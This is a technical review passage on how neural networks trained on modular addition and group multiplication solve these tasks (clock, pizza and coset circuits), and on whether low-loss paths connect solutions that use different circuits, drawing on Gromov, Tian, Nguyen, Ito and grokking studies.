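Wu and colleagues judged each explanation by how much it helps prove about a trained network's accuracy. Their program uses the network's weights and a proposed interpretation to build an idealized network that follows the interpretation exactly. With their own circuit, the idealized network has the same margin on every question, so a single run is enough to find the margin. A pizza circuit's margin, by contrast, depends on the inputs. The program then calculates an upper limit on the difference between the real and the idealized scores. Wherever that limit is smaller than the margin, the real network's answer must be right. The resulting bound on accuracy holds even if the interpretation is wrong, though it may then be too weak to be useful.

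They applied this to 100 networks trained on S₅. Running every pair of inputs took 2.20 seconds per network and showed an average accuracy of 100%. The coset explanation gave a lower bound on accuracy of 0% for every network. The combined explanation took 0.75 seconds and gave an average lower bound of 50.4%. Its bound was at least 95% for 45 of the networks and 0% for roughly half.

Of the 100 networks, 45 did not match the proposed circuit. In some of these, w varied across neurons, and these networks tended to have higher losses and larger weights. In others, some pairs of vectors were missing. The average guarantee for the remaining 55 networks was 91.7%. On A₅, 78% of networks did not match the circuit.

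All the networks fit both earlier descriptions, since their neurons used single representations and were nearly constant on cosets. Both descriptions can therefore be true of a network whose computation nobody fully understands. A poor bound is harder to interpret than a good one, because it can also result from a wasteful proof. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they may have been needlessly pessimistic when they turned the coset explanation into a bound. They also failed to get meaningful bounds on the loss, but this hardly matters for measuring a barrier, since 14,400 pairs are few enough to compute the loss exactly.

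### Dihedral groups and later work

More recent studies extend the coset idea to other groups. A dihedral group consists of the rotations and reflections of a regular polygon, and S₃ is the dihedral group of the triangle. In *The Representations of Deep Neural Networks Trained on Dihedral Group Multiplication*, McCracken, Wei and colleagues found neurons that respond to cosets and approximate cosets. *Deep neural networks divide and conquer dihedral multiplication* reports that networks with and without attention learn the same divide-and-conquer algorithm. As in the abstract algorithm for modular addition, each cluster of neurons narrows down the answer, and the number of clusters needed grows only logarithmically. In *Interpreting deep neural networks trained on elementary p groups reveals algorithmic structure*, McCracken, Hilgert and colleagues (2026) describe a multidimensional version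 of the Chinese Remainder Theorem for another family of groups.

A summary of the dihedral work from Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, mentions the conjecture that networks use a divide-and-conquer algorithm for every group multiplication task. If that is right, networks that learn different representations from different random seeds still use the same algorithm at this level of description.

### What groups add to a connectivity test

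The transformers trained on S₅ provide matched comparisons that the clock and pizza studies lack. The networks from seeds 3 and 4 learned the same representations, while those from seeds 1 and 3 learned mostly different ones. All three networks have the same architecture and a very low loss, so one could compare the barriers for the two pairs in a single loss landscape without converting one architecture into another.

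Circuits that use different representations also differ more than circuits that use different frequencies. When p is prime, multiplying all the numbers by a constant turns a circuit of one frequency into a circuit of any other, so the two differ only in how they label the numbers. But no relabeling of S₅ that respects composition turns the standard representation into sign-standard. Both Chughtai and colleagues and Wu and colleagues would still say that networks with these two representations follow the same general algorithm. A barrier between two such networks would show that a difference in circuits can produce a barrier, but not that the barrier indicates a difference in algorithms.

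Verified bounds are a stricter basis for labeling the networks than the cutoffs on continuous scales that define the clock and pizza labels. A bound near 100% proves that a network's weights are close enough to a specified circuit to guarantee its answers. If two complete circuits use the same representation and the same set of vectors, their neurons correspond one to one, so a researcher would know the right alignment in advance and could check whether a matching algorithm finds it.

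The best-separated pairs and the verified networks come from different architectures. The proofs cover only networks without attention, and all four S₅ networks of that kind in the seven-group comparison learned the standard representation. A test would therefore need either a search through many more seeds for verified networks with little in common, or a version of the proof that covers transformers.

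None of the three main studies interpolated between the weights of networks trained from different seeds or aligned those networks' neurons. Chughtai and colleagues compared which representations the networks had learned, and Stander and colleagues compared which subgroups the networks used. Wu and colleagues came closest. They measured the distance between each trained network's weights and an idealized version, and replaced some of the weights with idealized ones. In the networks that fit their circuit, replacing all of the weights lowered the loss, but they did not measure the loss at points between the trained and idealized weights.

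## Barriers and paths calculated for exact solutions

For modular addition, one can write down weights that solve the task and calculate the loss along a path between two solutions without training a network. Gromov supplied the first such weights. The barriers and curved paths below are unpublished results, derived from Gromov's formulas by trigonometry. They describe idealized networks, which trained networks may or may not resemble.

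### Gromov's solution

The network has one hidden layer, no attention and no biases, and each hidden neuron squares its input. As before, x, y and z are the angles of a, b and a candidate answer c at frequency k. A neuron with phases φ and ψ adds this amount to the score of c:

[cos(x + φ) + cos(y + ψ)]² · cos(z + φ + ψ)

Multiplying this out gives nine waves. One is ½ cos(x + y − z), which is half the clock's score and contains neither phase. The other eight contain phases, for example ¼ cos(2x − z + φ − ψ). If each frequency has many neurons with independent random phases, those eight waves average out and only the clock's score remains. If the network also uses all (p − 1)/2 frequencies equally, the cosines add up to (p − 1)/2 for the right answer and −½ for every wrong one.

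Both the cancellation and the accuracy improve with width. Gromov found that trained networks cancel the unwanted waves better than networks with random phases, because the optimizer can tune the phases. It is less clear that gradient descent finds this particular solution. Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024), who used the same architecture in *Why Do You Grok?*, remark that in their experience gradient descent did not seem to find it. They also constructed weights that solve the task exactly with 8p hidden neurons, without relying on random cancellation.

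The same architecture can hold a pizza. If every neuron has φ = ψ, two more of the nine waves lose their phases, and the average contribution becomes

cos²((x − y)/2) · cos(x + y − z)

This is the pizza algorithm's score with the cosine squared instead of its absolute value. As with ReLU neurons, independent phases therefore give a clock-like network and equal phases give a pizza-like one, and both networks belong to the same loss landscape.

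### Matching neurons of different frequencies

Bringing two networks' weights as close together as possible, as weight matching does, means maximizing the sum of the inner products between paired neurons. For waves of frequencies k and l, both between 1 and (p − 1)/2, the inner product is

Σ cos(2πka/p + φ) · cos(2πla/p + φ′) = (p/2) cos(φ − φ′) if k = l, and 0 otherwise

where the sum runs over all p values of a. If two networks have no frequency in common, every order of the neurons leaves them at the same distance, so weight matching has nothing to match. Activation matching has the same problem here. Over the full table of questions, the squared outputs of neurons at different frequencies are uncorrelated.

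### Halfway between two wide networks

Take two wide clock-like networks, A and B, with independent phases, and leave their neurons in whatever order they happen to have. Write u²v for the contribution of a neuron in A, where u is its input and v its outgoing weight, and u′²v′ for the neuron in the same position in B. Halfway between the networks, that position contributes

(½u + ½u′)² · (½v + ½v′) = ⅛ (u²v + u′²v′ + u²v′ + u′²v + 2uu′v + 2uu′v′)

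In each of the last four terms, one of the networks supplies only a single factor, either u or v. The phases of that factor are random and independent of the rest of the term, so the term averages to zero over many neurons. With f_A and f_B for the two networks' scores, what remains is

⅛ (f_A + f_B)

If both networks use all frequencies equally, f_A and f_B are the same, and the scores at the midpoint are a quarter as large. The ranking of the answers doesn't change, so the midpoint network still gets every answer right, but its margin falls to a quarter. At a general point α on the line, the scores are multiplied by 1 − 3α(1 − α), which is smallest at the midpoint.

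When all wrong answers have the same score and the correct answer leads them by a margin m, the cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + (p − 1)e⁻ᵐ). For p = 113, the loss is about 0.0000002 at the endpoints, where the margin is 20, and 0.56 at the midpoint, where the margin is 5. A clear loss barrier therefore separates the two networks, even though they have the same algorithm and the same scores, and accuracy is 100% along the whole line between them.

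The size of this barrier depends heavily on the scale of the weights. If every weight were 26% larger, the scores would double, because they are cubic in the weights. The margin would then be 40 at the ends and 10 in the middle, and the barrier would shrink to 0.005. Multiplying the midpoint's scores by four would remove the barrier. Ito and colleagues applied this kind of calibration to image classifiers. Under squared error, which Gromov used, the midpoint's output reaches only a quarter of each target, so its loss is 56% of the loss of a network that always outputs zero.

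If A and B have no frequency in common, the midpoint still has the scores ⅛(f_A + f_B), and its margin is at least a quarter of the average of A's and B's margins. If A and B both have margins of 20, the midpoint's loss is at most 0.56, and it is lower if only a few wrong answers come close to the right one. Reordering the neurons cannot restore the lost score, because under any order the cross terms add nothing to the right answer's score when averaged over all questions. Different frequencies can therefore create a barrier between two networks that use the same algorithm.

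### Aligned networks, including a clock and a pizza

Alignment does help when the frequencies are the same. If the phases of two paired neurons differ by δ and ε, the midpoint keeps this share of their useful wave:

cos(δ/2) · cos(ε/2) · cos((δ + ε)/2)

The share averages ¼ over random phase differences, which agrees with the calculation above, and is 98% if both phases differ by 10°. In very wide networks, every neuron has a close counterpart, so aligned networks keep their margin and the barrier disappears. Clock-like networks need to be much wider than pizza-like ones for this to happen, because their neurons have two free phases instead of one. A grid of phases in steps of 10° requires 1,296 neurons per frequency in a clock-like network and 36 in a pizza-like network.

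One can also align a clock-like network with a pizza-like one. Suppose a clock-like neuron has the phases m + d/2 and m − d/2, with d between −180° and 180°. Its closest counterpart in the pizza-like network has both phases equal to m. Since m is evenly spread around the circle, this pairs the neurons one to one. Averaging over m and d gives the score halfway between the networks:

[0.41 + 0.28 cos(x − y)] · cos(x + y − z)

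The clock-like network has 0.5 in place of the bracket, and the pizza-like one has 0.5 + 0.5 cos(x − y), so the midpoint behaves much like a blend of the two.

For p = 113 with all frequencies, suppose the clock-like network has a margin of 20. The pizza-like network then has a margin of 10 whenever a and b differ, because the candidates 2a and 2b score closer to the right answer than any other wrong answer does. The margin is 10.7 at the midpoint between the two networks and reaches its minimum of 9.2 about a fifth of the way from the pizza-like network to the clock-like one. The barrier is roughly 0.0001, several thousand times smaller than the barrier of 0.56 between two unaligned clock-like networks.

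In this setting, the barrier depends on neuron order and frequency, and barely on the difference between clock-like and pizza-like scores. If these are two algorithms, they are effectively linearly connected. The result doesn't directly apply to the transformers that Zhong and colleagues compared, where attention can multiply waves before they reach the neurons.

### ReLU neurons and finite width

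With ReLU neurons, the midpoint network's scores no longer split into separate terms. For clock-like networks with independent phases, averaging numerically over the phases gives midpoint scores that are 29% of the original scores instead of 25%. The midpoint loss for a margin of 20 then falls from 0.56 to about 0.31. Gromov reports that the same cosine weights work with ReLU but need a wider layer to reach full accuracy.

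In a layer of limited width, the unwanted waves do not cancel completely. The useful wave grows in proportion to the number of neurons, while the uncancelled remainder grows only with the square root of that number. Averaging two networks shrinks the useful wave more than the remainder, so by a rough estimate the midpoint needs two to three times as many neurons as the original networks to be equally reliable. In narrow networks, some answers at the midpoint could therefore be wrong, and calibration would not correct them.

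### A curved path between any two circuits

Now suppose that A's circuit uses one set of neurons, B's circuit uses another, and all other weights are zero. Multiply A's weights by s and B's by t, and put both circuits in one network. Its scores are

s³ f_A + t³ f_B

because each neuron's contribution contains two factors of its incoming weights and one of its outgoing weight. On the straight line, s + t = 1, and the scores shrink to ⅛(f_A + f_B) halfway. On the curve s³ + t³ = 1, they are a weighted average of the two networks' scores, so the margin never falls below the smaller of the two margins. The loss never rises above the corresponding average of the two losses either, because cross-entropy and squared error are both convex in the scores. Halfway along this curve, s and t are both 0.79 instead of 0.5. For ReLU networks without biases, the condition is s² + t² = 1.

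This argument does not depend on what the circuits compute internally, so one could use the clock algorithm and the other the pizza algorithm. Nonlinear connectivity is therefore not evidence about mechanism when a network has room for both circuits.

A path from a wide network A with no idle neurons can start by emptying half of the layer. If A's neurons are split at random into two halves, each half produces scores about half as large as A's. One half can then grow while the other shrinks to zero, with the cubes of their scaling factors always adding up to 2. B grows in the empty half as A shrinks, then spreads over the whole layer in the same way. In the limit of infinite width, a path without margin loss therefore joins any two networks of Gromov's kind, even if they share no frequencies.

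### Solutions built from smaller networks

Tian (2024), in *Composing Global Solutions to Reasoning Tasks via Algebraic Objects in Neural Nets*, showed that exact solutions need far fewer neurons. The paper covers the same architecture, trained with squared error on modular addition or on any other group operation in which order doesn't matter.

Tian writes each neuron's weights as a mixture of waves with complex coefficients. The loss depends on these coefficients only through "sum potentials". A sum potential multiplies three coefficients of each neuron and adds the products over all neurons. A network solves the task if the potentials for the useful waves equal 1 and the potentials for the unwanted waves equal 0.

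Two operations build larger networks from smaller ones. Adding two networks puts their neurons side by side. Multiplying them creates one neuron for every pair of neurons, with the coefficients of the pair multiplied together. Like the whole numbers, networks with these operations form a semi-ring, a system with addition and multiplication but not necessarily subtraction. Adding networks adds their potentials, and multiplying networks multiplies their potentials. So if one small network makes some of the unwanted potentials zero and another makes the rest zero, their product makes them all zero, while the useful potentials, which equal 1 in both, stay at 1.

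One solution has six neurons per frequency, which Tian calls order 6, and is a product of a two-neuron and a three-neuron network. In its simplest version, the two-neuron part uses the identity

(u + w)² − (u − w)² = 4uw

to multiply a wave in a by a wave in b without error. The three-neuron part repeats this with phases of 0°, 120° and 240°, and the sum is

Σ 4 cos(x + φ) cos(y + φ) cos(z + 2φ) = 3 cos(x + y − z)

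Six squaring neurons compute the clock's score exactly. The three-neuron part alone has φ = ψ, so by the earlier calculation it is an exact pizza. Tian obtained this three-neuron solution by training a network for p = 7 with one term of the loss removed. The full squared error penalizes this solution because the pizza's scores are uneven across answers and questions.

Another solution, called order 4, uses four neurons for most frequencies. A four-neuron group by itself gives each candidate answer a bonus or penalty that is the same for every question. A slightly modified six-neuron group at one frequency can cancel these bonuses and penalties for all the other frequencies. The whole network then needs 2p neurons, compared with 3(p − 1) if every frequency has six.

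Trained networks match these constructions closely. Tian trained networks with 512 hidden neurons for moduli of 23, 71 and 127, with weight decay on 90% of the table. About 95% of the solutions found at individual frequencies factored into the predicted parts. Among these, the share with four neurons rose from 47% for modulus 23 to 83% for modulus 127. Other solutions that the theory allows never appeared, so the algebra alone doesn't explain which solutions training finds.

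These results make the curved path relevant to trained networks. For modulus 71 there are 35 frequencies with at most six neurons each, so a circuit uses no more than 210 of the 512 neurons. If weight decay leaves the other neurons' weights close to zero, reordering B's neurons can align its circuit with idle neurons in A, and the curve s³ + t³ = 1 then joins the two networks at almost constant loss.

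### From a lookup table to a clock

Tian's Theorem 5 applies to a network z that is the product of a smaller network z′ and another factor. If z and z′ both solve the task perfectly, a zero-loss path connects z to z′ padded with unused neurons. In a simple case, z consists of two weakened copies of the same circuit, and one copy can grow while the other disappears. Tian concludes that weight decay favors the smaller network because it can solve the task with smaller weights.

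The theorem joins two solutions only when one is a factor of the other. Tian left open whether such a path leads from a lookup table to a simpler solution. A lookup table is also an exact solution in this architecture. It has one neuron for each question, with a weight of 1 from each of the question's two numbers and a weight of 1 to its answer. Given that question, the neuron receives 2 and outputs 4. Neurons that share only one number with the question output 1 each, and these outputs add up to 2 for each wrong answer. The right answer therefore always scores higher than every wrong answer by the same amount. Apart from a constant and an overall scale, these scores exactly match those of an ideal clock network that uses all frequencies.

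Pure memorization and the clock algorithm are nonlinearly connected if the layer has room for both circuits. For p = 113, the lookup table takes 12,769 neurons and Tian's smallest solution takes 226, so a layer with 12,995 neurons can hold both. The loss then stays at zero along the curved path s³ + t³ = 1, and every network on the path gives the same answers. Whether the two solutions are connected in a layer without room for both remains open.

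A gradual exchange of this kind also seems to happen during training. The blog post *Visible loss landscape basins don’t correspond to distinct algorithms* notes that in the network studied by Nanda and colleagues, the general circuit began forming near the start of training, while memorization still determined the output.

### The general connectivity theorem

Nguyen (2019), in *On Connected Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning*, proved a more general theorem that applies to any task. In certain wide networks, a path joins any two sets of weights without the loss exceeding the higher endpoint loss. The first hidden layer needs at least twice as many neurons as training examples, and the later layers must get narrower toward the output. The activation function must be strictly increasing and unbounded in both directions, as leaky ReLU is. For ordinary ReLU, every hidden layer needs that width.

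Nguyen (2021), in *A Note on Connectivity of Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning*, lowered the requirement for the first case to one neuron more than the number of examples. The proof extends the spare-neuron trick from the |x| example. With more neurons than examples, at least one neuron's outputs on the training set are a weighted sum of the others'. Its outgoing weights can move to those other neurons without changing the network's answers on the training set, and its incoming weights can then change freely. Repeating this turns A's first layer into B's, one neuron at a time. In a network with one hidden layer, only the outgoing weights then differ, and a straight line between them has no barrier because the loss is convex in those weights.

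Nguyen also gave cases in which a network with one fewer neuron has disconnected solutions. The example is again a pair of networks that differ only in the order of two neurons. It requires as many linearly independent labels as hidden neurons, so for modular addition it could apply only to layers with at most p neurons.

Lubana and colleagues relied on the 2019 theorem when they argued that low-loss paths also join networks with different mechanisms. A commenter on the blog post pointed out that the theorem requires two hidden neurons per training example. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so the first layer would need 100,000 neurons. The theorem also covers only fully connected networks, not convolutional image classifiers such as ResNet-18, so it doesn't explain the curved paths that Lubana and colleagues found experimentally between such classifiers.

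The table compares the hidden-layer widths for p = 113, when the training set is the whole table of questions.

| Hidden neurons | Sufficient for |
|---|---|
| 226 | Tian's mixture of four- and six-neuron groups |
| 336 | Tian's solution with six neurons per frequency |
| 904 | The exact solution of Mohamadi and colleagues |
| 12,769 | A lookup table |
| 12,770 | Nguyen's 2021 theorem, with leaky ReLU |
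| 25,538 | Nguyen's 2019 theorem |

The theorem thus applies only to networks large enough to memorize every question. It doesn't apply to Gromov's network at any width, because the theorem requires an activation function that is strictly increasing and is not a combination of shifted copies of itself. Squaring fails both conditions, because it isn't strictly increasing and x² = 3(x − 1)² − 3(x − 2)² + (x − 3)². The curved path calculated above doesn't need either condition.

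### Barriers from rescaling

Networks that compute the same function can have a very high barrier between them. Multiplying a squaring neuron's incoming weights by g and dividing its outgoing weights by g² leaves its contribution unchanged. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* uses such rescalings to prove that barriers under squared error can be arbitrarily high, even between solutions in the same connected region. But if the weights are bounded, the barrier between rescaled copies of a solution is also bounded.

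For Gromov's network with g = 10, the midpoint multiplies every score by a factor of 5.5² × 0.505, or about 15. The squared error there is about 200 times that of always outputting zero. Under cross-entropy there is no barrier, because the factor is at least 1 everywhere on the line for every positive g, and larger scores only increase the margin of a network that is always right. Whether a barrier exists between these two networks therefore depends on the loss function, although their mechanism is the same by any definition.

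The paper also gives a curved path of constant loss, on which the scaling factor changes gradually from 1 to g while the outgoing weights compensate. The curvature of such a path limits how far the straight line between its endpoints can be from the solutions. If κ is the largest curvature and D is the distance between the endpoints, this limit is about κD²/8 when κD is small.

Weight decay makes extreme rescaling unlikely. For a squaring neuron, the sum of squared weights is smallest when the incoming weights account for two thirds of it. Gromov's neurons already have this balance because their two incoming waves and one outgoing wave are equal in size.

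### Independent computations in one set of weights

The midpoint calculation has a counterpart in trained image classifiers. In their first paper on merging without alignment, Ito and colleagues found that each layer of a merged wide network outputs approximately

λ^ℓ · (output of A) + (1 − λ)^ℓ · (output of B)

where λ is A's share of the weights and ℓ is the number of the layer. In a two-layer ReLU network, the scores halfway would be ¼(f_A + f_B), or half their average. Gromov's neurons square their inputs, which adds another factor of ½ and gives ⅛(f_A + f_B).

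Two conditions are sufficient for this behavior in networks without biases. The first is that ReLU acts almost additively on the two networks' signals. The second, which Ito and colleagues call reciprocal orthogonality, is that each network's signals produce almost no response in the other network's next-layer weights. In Gromov's network, this second condition corresponds to the cancellation of the cross terms u²v′ and u′²v. Random phases make these terms cancel even though both networks use every neuron. In the image classifiers, the overlap itself is small because most neurons in very wide networks respond only weakly, and the strongly active ones are mostly different in the two networks.

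Strong weight decay seems important for this. When Ito and colleagues lowered it from 0.003 to 0.0001, both conditions failed in VGG-11 and ResNet-20 and large barriers appeared between the networks, so width alone is not enough.

In the 2026 follow-up, Ito and colleagues compared weight matching with their own search, which looks for a neuron order with little interference. For VGG-11 networks of ordinary width on CIFAR-10, the original networks had an average accuracy of 86.7%. Halfway between them, accuracy was 60.9% without reordering, 80.4% with weight matching and 87.1% with the new search. But for small networks trained on handwritten digits, weight matching did slightly better, with 97.6% compared with 96.7% to 97.1% for the new search.

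Ito and colleagues also measured the loss at the sum of the two networks' weights, where neither computation is scaled down. After calibration, the loss was low throughout the triangle between A, the reordered B and their sum. For the exact solutions, the curved path s³ + t³ = 1, or s² + t² = 1 for two ReLU layers, runs through the corresponding triangle.

The barrier between two networks can be low because their neurons match or because their computations don't interfere with each other. The scale of the scores at the midpoint helps distinguish these cases. Scores keep their scale if the neurons match, but shrink by a factor calculable from the architecture if the computations are independent. Calibrating the scores before measuring the barrier removes this evidence.

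## Low-loss paths observed between trained networks

Researchers have found low-loss paths between networks trained on modular addition by searching for them, by following a network through grokking, and by changing the learning rule of a network that had already grokked. All of these paths are curved, so they don't measure the loss barrier on the straight line between their endpoints. The few published straight-line measurements compare networks that shared part of their training. No study seems to have measured the barrier between a trained clock network and a trained pizza network, or between independent runs with different frequencies.

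### Changing one layer at a time

Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, trained pairs of transformers on addition mod 97, each from its own random starting weights, and then searched for a low-loss path between the two. (This is Yongding Tian, not the Tian who built exact solutions from smaller networks.) In ten repetitions, the loss on the path stayed below 0.0015 and accuracy above 99.85%. Guessing uniformly among the 97 answers would give a loss of 4.57.

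They measured both on the full table of 9,409 questions, so at most 14 answers were wrong at any point. Because losses are never negative, the average loss over any half of the table is at most 0.003, twice the average over the whole table. The path therefore has low loss on both halves, whichever half is used for training.

The same team had developed the search method for image classifiers. Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity*, start from network A and change one layer at a time until it is close to the same layer in network B. Each step has four parts:

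1. Move the layer's weights slightly toward B's.
2. Rescale them so that their variance returns to its value in A.
3. Train the network briefly to bring the loss back down.
4. Rescale the layer again.

The result is the next point on the path. The rescaling is needed because the average of two unrelated sets of weights has lower variance than either set, which makes further training harder. If the moved layer is s times A's weights plus t times B's, and the two sets are uncorrelated with zero mean and equal variance, then keeping the variance constant requires s² + t² = 1. The same condition keeps the scores at full strength when blending two exact ReLU circuits, but there it applies to all layers at once.

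Moving all the layers together worked for a small classifier of handwritten digits but failed for ResNet-18, so Tian and colleagues moved them in order from input to output. In the addition transformers, they moved the embedding first. In each of the two blocks, they then moved the queries, keys and values of each attention head, followed by the ReLU layer. They moved the output weights last. There were 28 parts in total, each moved in 400 steps. After each step, they trained on all 9,409 questions, with a target loss of 0.001 and a limit of 400 rounds.

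This method appears to be more reliable than the two from 2018. When Tian and colleagues ran the 2018 method that gradually bends a straight line, the highest loss on the path ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 across four runs, compared with about 2.3 for an untrained network. They also found a bug in the original code for the method that fits simple curves, and this bug had limited that method to networks close to each other. With extra tuning, their own method joined two ResNet-18 classifiers by a path on which the training loss stayed below 0.006.

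The search produces a chain of separate points, which doesn't show whether the loss stays low between them. Tian and colleagues measured the loss along straight lines between neighboring points for several image classifiers and found that it stayed low. The steps in the addition networks are also small, so high loss between points is unlikely.

General theorems about wide networks do not explain the result. Even Nguyen's weaker condition requires 9,410 neurons in the first hidden layer of a fully connected network, and these transformers have only 512 ReLU neurons in each block. Tian and colleagues conjecture that all weights with a loss below 0.0015 on the full table form a single connected region. If so, any clock and pizza networks of this architecture with a loss that low are nonlinearly connected. Ten successful searches are good evidence of such connections between networks from one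 training recipe, but weak evidence of them for solutions that this recipe rarely or never produces.

### What the search leaves unknown about the circuits

Tian and colleagues did not sort the endpoints into clocks and pizzas or compare their frequencies. They did plot the frequencies in one grokked network's output weights and found a few strong ones, as in other addition networks. Sorting the endpoints might have been difficult, since circular embeddings were rare in Zhong and colleagues' two-layer transformers.

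Two endpoints probably share few or no frequencies, like the networks Nanda and colleagues trained from different seeds. A path between them has to switch from one set of frequencies to the other without raising the loss. It also has to change what individual neurons do, because the method doesn't reorder neurons beforehand.

The order of the layers suggests that the switch happens while the embedding is partway between A's and B's. At that point the embedding contains both sets of waves, so training could build a circuit for B's frequencies while A's circuit still supplies the answers. Once the embedding is close to B's, it contains hardly any of A's waves, and the later layers can no longer rely on them. Measuring the frequencies along the path would test this guess.

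The intermediate networks may also have memorized some answers. For ResNet-18, the loss on new pictures rose along the path even though the training loss stayed low. The addition experiment could not have revealed a similar problem, because the search trained on every question and left none for testing. The low loss therefore shows that the intermediate networks answer correctly, but not that they all use a general circuit.

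### Grokking as a path

Training can produce a low-loss path between two different solutions. Early in grokking, a network has memorized the training questions, and by the end it has a general circuit. Its training loss stays low from the first stage to the second.

Nanda and colleagues tracked this change with two modified losses, which they called progress measures. Both use the five key frequencies of the final network. To calculate the restricted loss, they kept only the constant term of the network's scores and the waves in a + b at those frequencies. To calculate the excluded loss, they removed the key frequencies from the scores and measured the loss on the training questions.

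The excluded loss measures how much the network relies on the general circuit for the questions it was trained on. Memorized answers should be spread over many frequencies, so removing five frequencies would do them little harm, but it would eliminate answers that come from the circuit.

| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | High | High | Falls |
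| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

During circuit formation, the ordinary training and test losses hardly change, although the network increasingly uses the key frequencies for its training answers. The restricted loss begins to fall before the test loss does, so the unfinished circuit already gives better answers without the other parts of the scores. In the complete network, memorization still dominates the answers to new questions until weight decay removes it during cleanup.

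Nanda and colleagues identified the key frequencies from the finished network, so these measures could not have predicted which frequencies it would use. This limitation doesn't affect the question of paths. For about 8,000 epochs, the network contained both a working memorized solution to the training questions and a growing general circuit, in changing proportions.

The path is curved. Training loss stays low along it, but loss on the held-out questions is high for most of the way. By contrast, the path that Tian and colleagues found by searching has low loss on the whole table.

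Tian and colleagues describe grokking as movement within the region of low training loss toward the part where the loss on new questions is also low. In their run, training accuracy reached 100% after about 1,000 epochs, but the training loss then fell from roughly 0.002 to 0.0002 as the network began to generalize. The weights therefore kept moving after the network had answered every training question correctly. The training loss also had brief spikes along the way.

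Once a network has fitted its training questions, its weights can change in many directions without changing its answers to them. *Grokking Can Be Steered* measured how much weight lay in those directions at the end of training. The average was between 5.3 and 8.5 for learning rules that led to grokking, and between 26 and 135 for rules under which the network only memorized. This fits the idea that weight decay moves the network through weights that answer the training questions equally well until it reaches a simpler solution. However, the measure did not predict the outcome among runs that used the same learning rule.

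Training doesn't necessarily get from one low-loss solution to another. Tian and colleagues showed this by changing how they divided the table. In a random half, about 75% of the sums appear in at least one order, as a + b or b + a. When they kept both orders of every sum in the same half, the training questions covered only 50% of the sums. In ten runs with different seeds and divisions, the networks fitted the training questions but never generalized. A general circuit would also have fitted those questions, but training did not produce one. Grokking returned when they separated enough of the pairs to cover about 68% of the sums.

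These runs also show that the architecture can memorize about half of the table, so the intermediate networks in the path search could have relied considerably on memorization.

A memorizing network and its grokked successor have different mechanisms under Lubana and colleagues' behavioral definition, if the labels are updated after an intervention. Replacing the input *a* with a random number often turns a training question into a new one, which the memorizing network gets wrong and the grokked network gets right. Grokking therefore provides another curved path that joins different mechanisms at low training loss, like the paths Lubana and colleagues found between image classifiers. The training loss on the straight line between the two stages would be more informative. If it stayed low, these two trained networks would be a counterexample to the claim that a barrier always separates different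 mechanisms.

### What counts as a basin

The results of Nanda and colleagues led to a dispute about "basins", the valleys where people imagine trained networks lie. The forum post *Visible loss landscape basins don’t correspond to distinct algorithms* criticizes a common picture of grokking, in which the network settles at the bottom of a basin for memorization, wanders there, and eventually finds a way into a separate basin for the general algorithm.

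In the post's account, by contrast, training builds both algorithms at once. The slope of the loss points mostly toward better memorization, but also slightly toward the general circuit. An apparent basin in a plot of the loss reflects whichever algorithm currently influences the answers most, and another algorithm can grow in the same network without showing up in the plot.

The post places the beginning of the general circuit near the start of training, which is earlier than the evidence supports. Nanda and colleagues found that the key frequencies were unused during the first 1,400 epochs. But the main point doesn't depend on the exact date, because the two solutions coexisted for thousands of epochs afterward.

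One commenter objected that the studies by Lubana and colleagues and Juneja and colleagues had found the opposite in more realistic networks. The commenter read them as showing that two networks share a basin, after their neurons are reordered, if and only if they have similar structure and generalize in similar ways. Another participant replied that those studies tested straight lines, and that Lubana and colleagues had also found curved low-loss paths between dissimilar networks. The two sides were using "basin" differently. A basin can contain several mechanisms if the word means any connected region of low loss, but whether it can is still an open question if all straight lines within the region must also have low loss.

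A further reply proposed defining a basin more strictly, as a region in which every point implements the same algorithm, with the same internal representations as well as the same answers. Its points would differ only by symmetries of the network. Under this definition, each new piece of circuitry would put the network into a different basin, and a network would pass through dozens of basins or more during grokking. Someone asked whether the smooth curves of Nanda and colleagues contradicted this, and the commenter said they did not.

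The commenter was right about the curves. They show the loss along the route that training took but not along the straight lines between points on that route, so they can't show how many basins the route crossed.

The stricter definition has a more serious problem, which is that it would count almost every moment of circuit formation as a separate basin. No symmetry turns a network that is 40% general circuit and 60% memorization into one that is 41% and 59%, so the number of basins would be infinite. The definition also makes it true by convention that different algorithms have different basins, so no measurement of loss could count against that claim.

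Defining basins by loss barriers avoids this, because one can then check whether basins match algorithms. The exact solutions suggest that they do not. In Gromov's architecture, there is almost no barrier between aligned clock-like and pizza-like networks, while two clock-like networks with different frequencies can have a clear barrier between them. By this definition, the post's title is correct for these idealized networks, but not for the reason the post gives.

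### Spreading one algorithm over more neurons

The third kind of path changes how many neurons carry out an algorithm. The addition networks in *Grokking Can Be Steered* have two hidden layers of 256 ReLU neurons. The researchers estimated how many neurons in the first layer were really in use with the formula

effective number of neurons = (Σ aⱼ)² / Σ aⱼ²

where aⱼ is the length of the list of outgoing weights of neuron j. If 100 neurons have equally large outgoing weights and the other 156 have none, the effective number is 100.

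Under the standard learning rule, Adam with weight decay, the effective number was about 154, and about 84 neurons were nearly unused. Weight decay pulls every neuron's weights toward zero, and a weak learning signal is too small to offset this pull. The researchers then rescaled the learning signals to be equally strong for all neurons in the layer, without changing their direction. Networks trained from scratch with this rule had an effective number of about 254.

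To see whether a finished circuit could change in the same way, they trained networks for 20,000 epochs under one rule, then for 30,000 more under the other. The table gives averages over three seeds.

| First rule | Second rule | Effective neurons before the switch | Effective neurons at the end | Final test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Equalized | 157 | 254 | 99.7% |
| Equalized | Standard | 253 | 185 | 99.0% |
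| Standard | Standard | 157 | 156 | 99.7% |
| Equalized | Equalized | 253 | 253 | 97.5% |

Test accuracy stayed above 95% throughout both switches. In the controls (last two rows), extra training alone did not redistribute the circuit. The effective numbers were about the same even after 200,000 epochs under a single rule.

The two directions differed greatly in speed. After the switch to the equalized rule, the effective number passed 243 within 300 epochs. After the reverse switch, it was still falling when the experiment ended. Training may move along a path much more easily in one direction than in the other, even though the path itself can be followed both ways.

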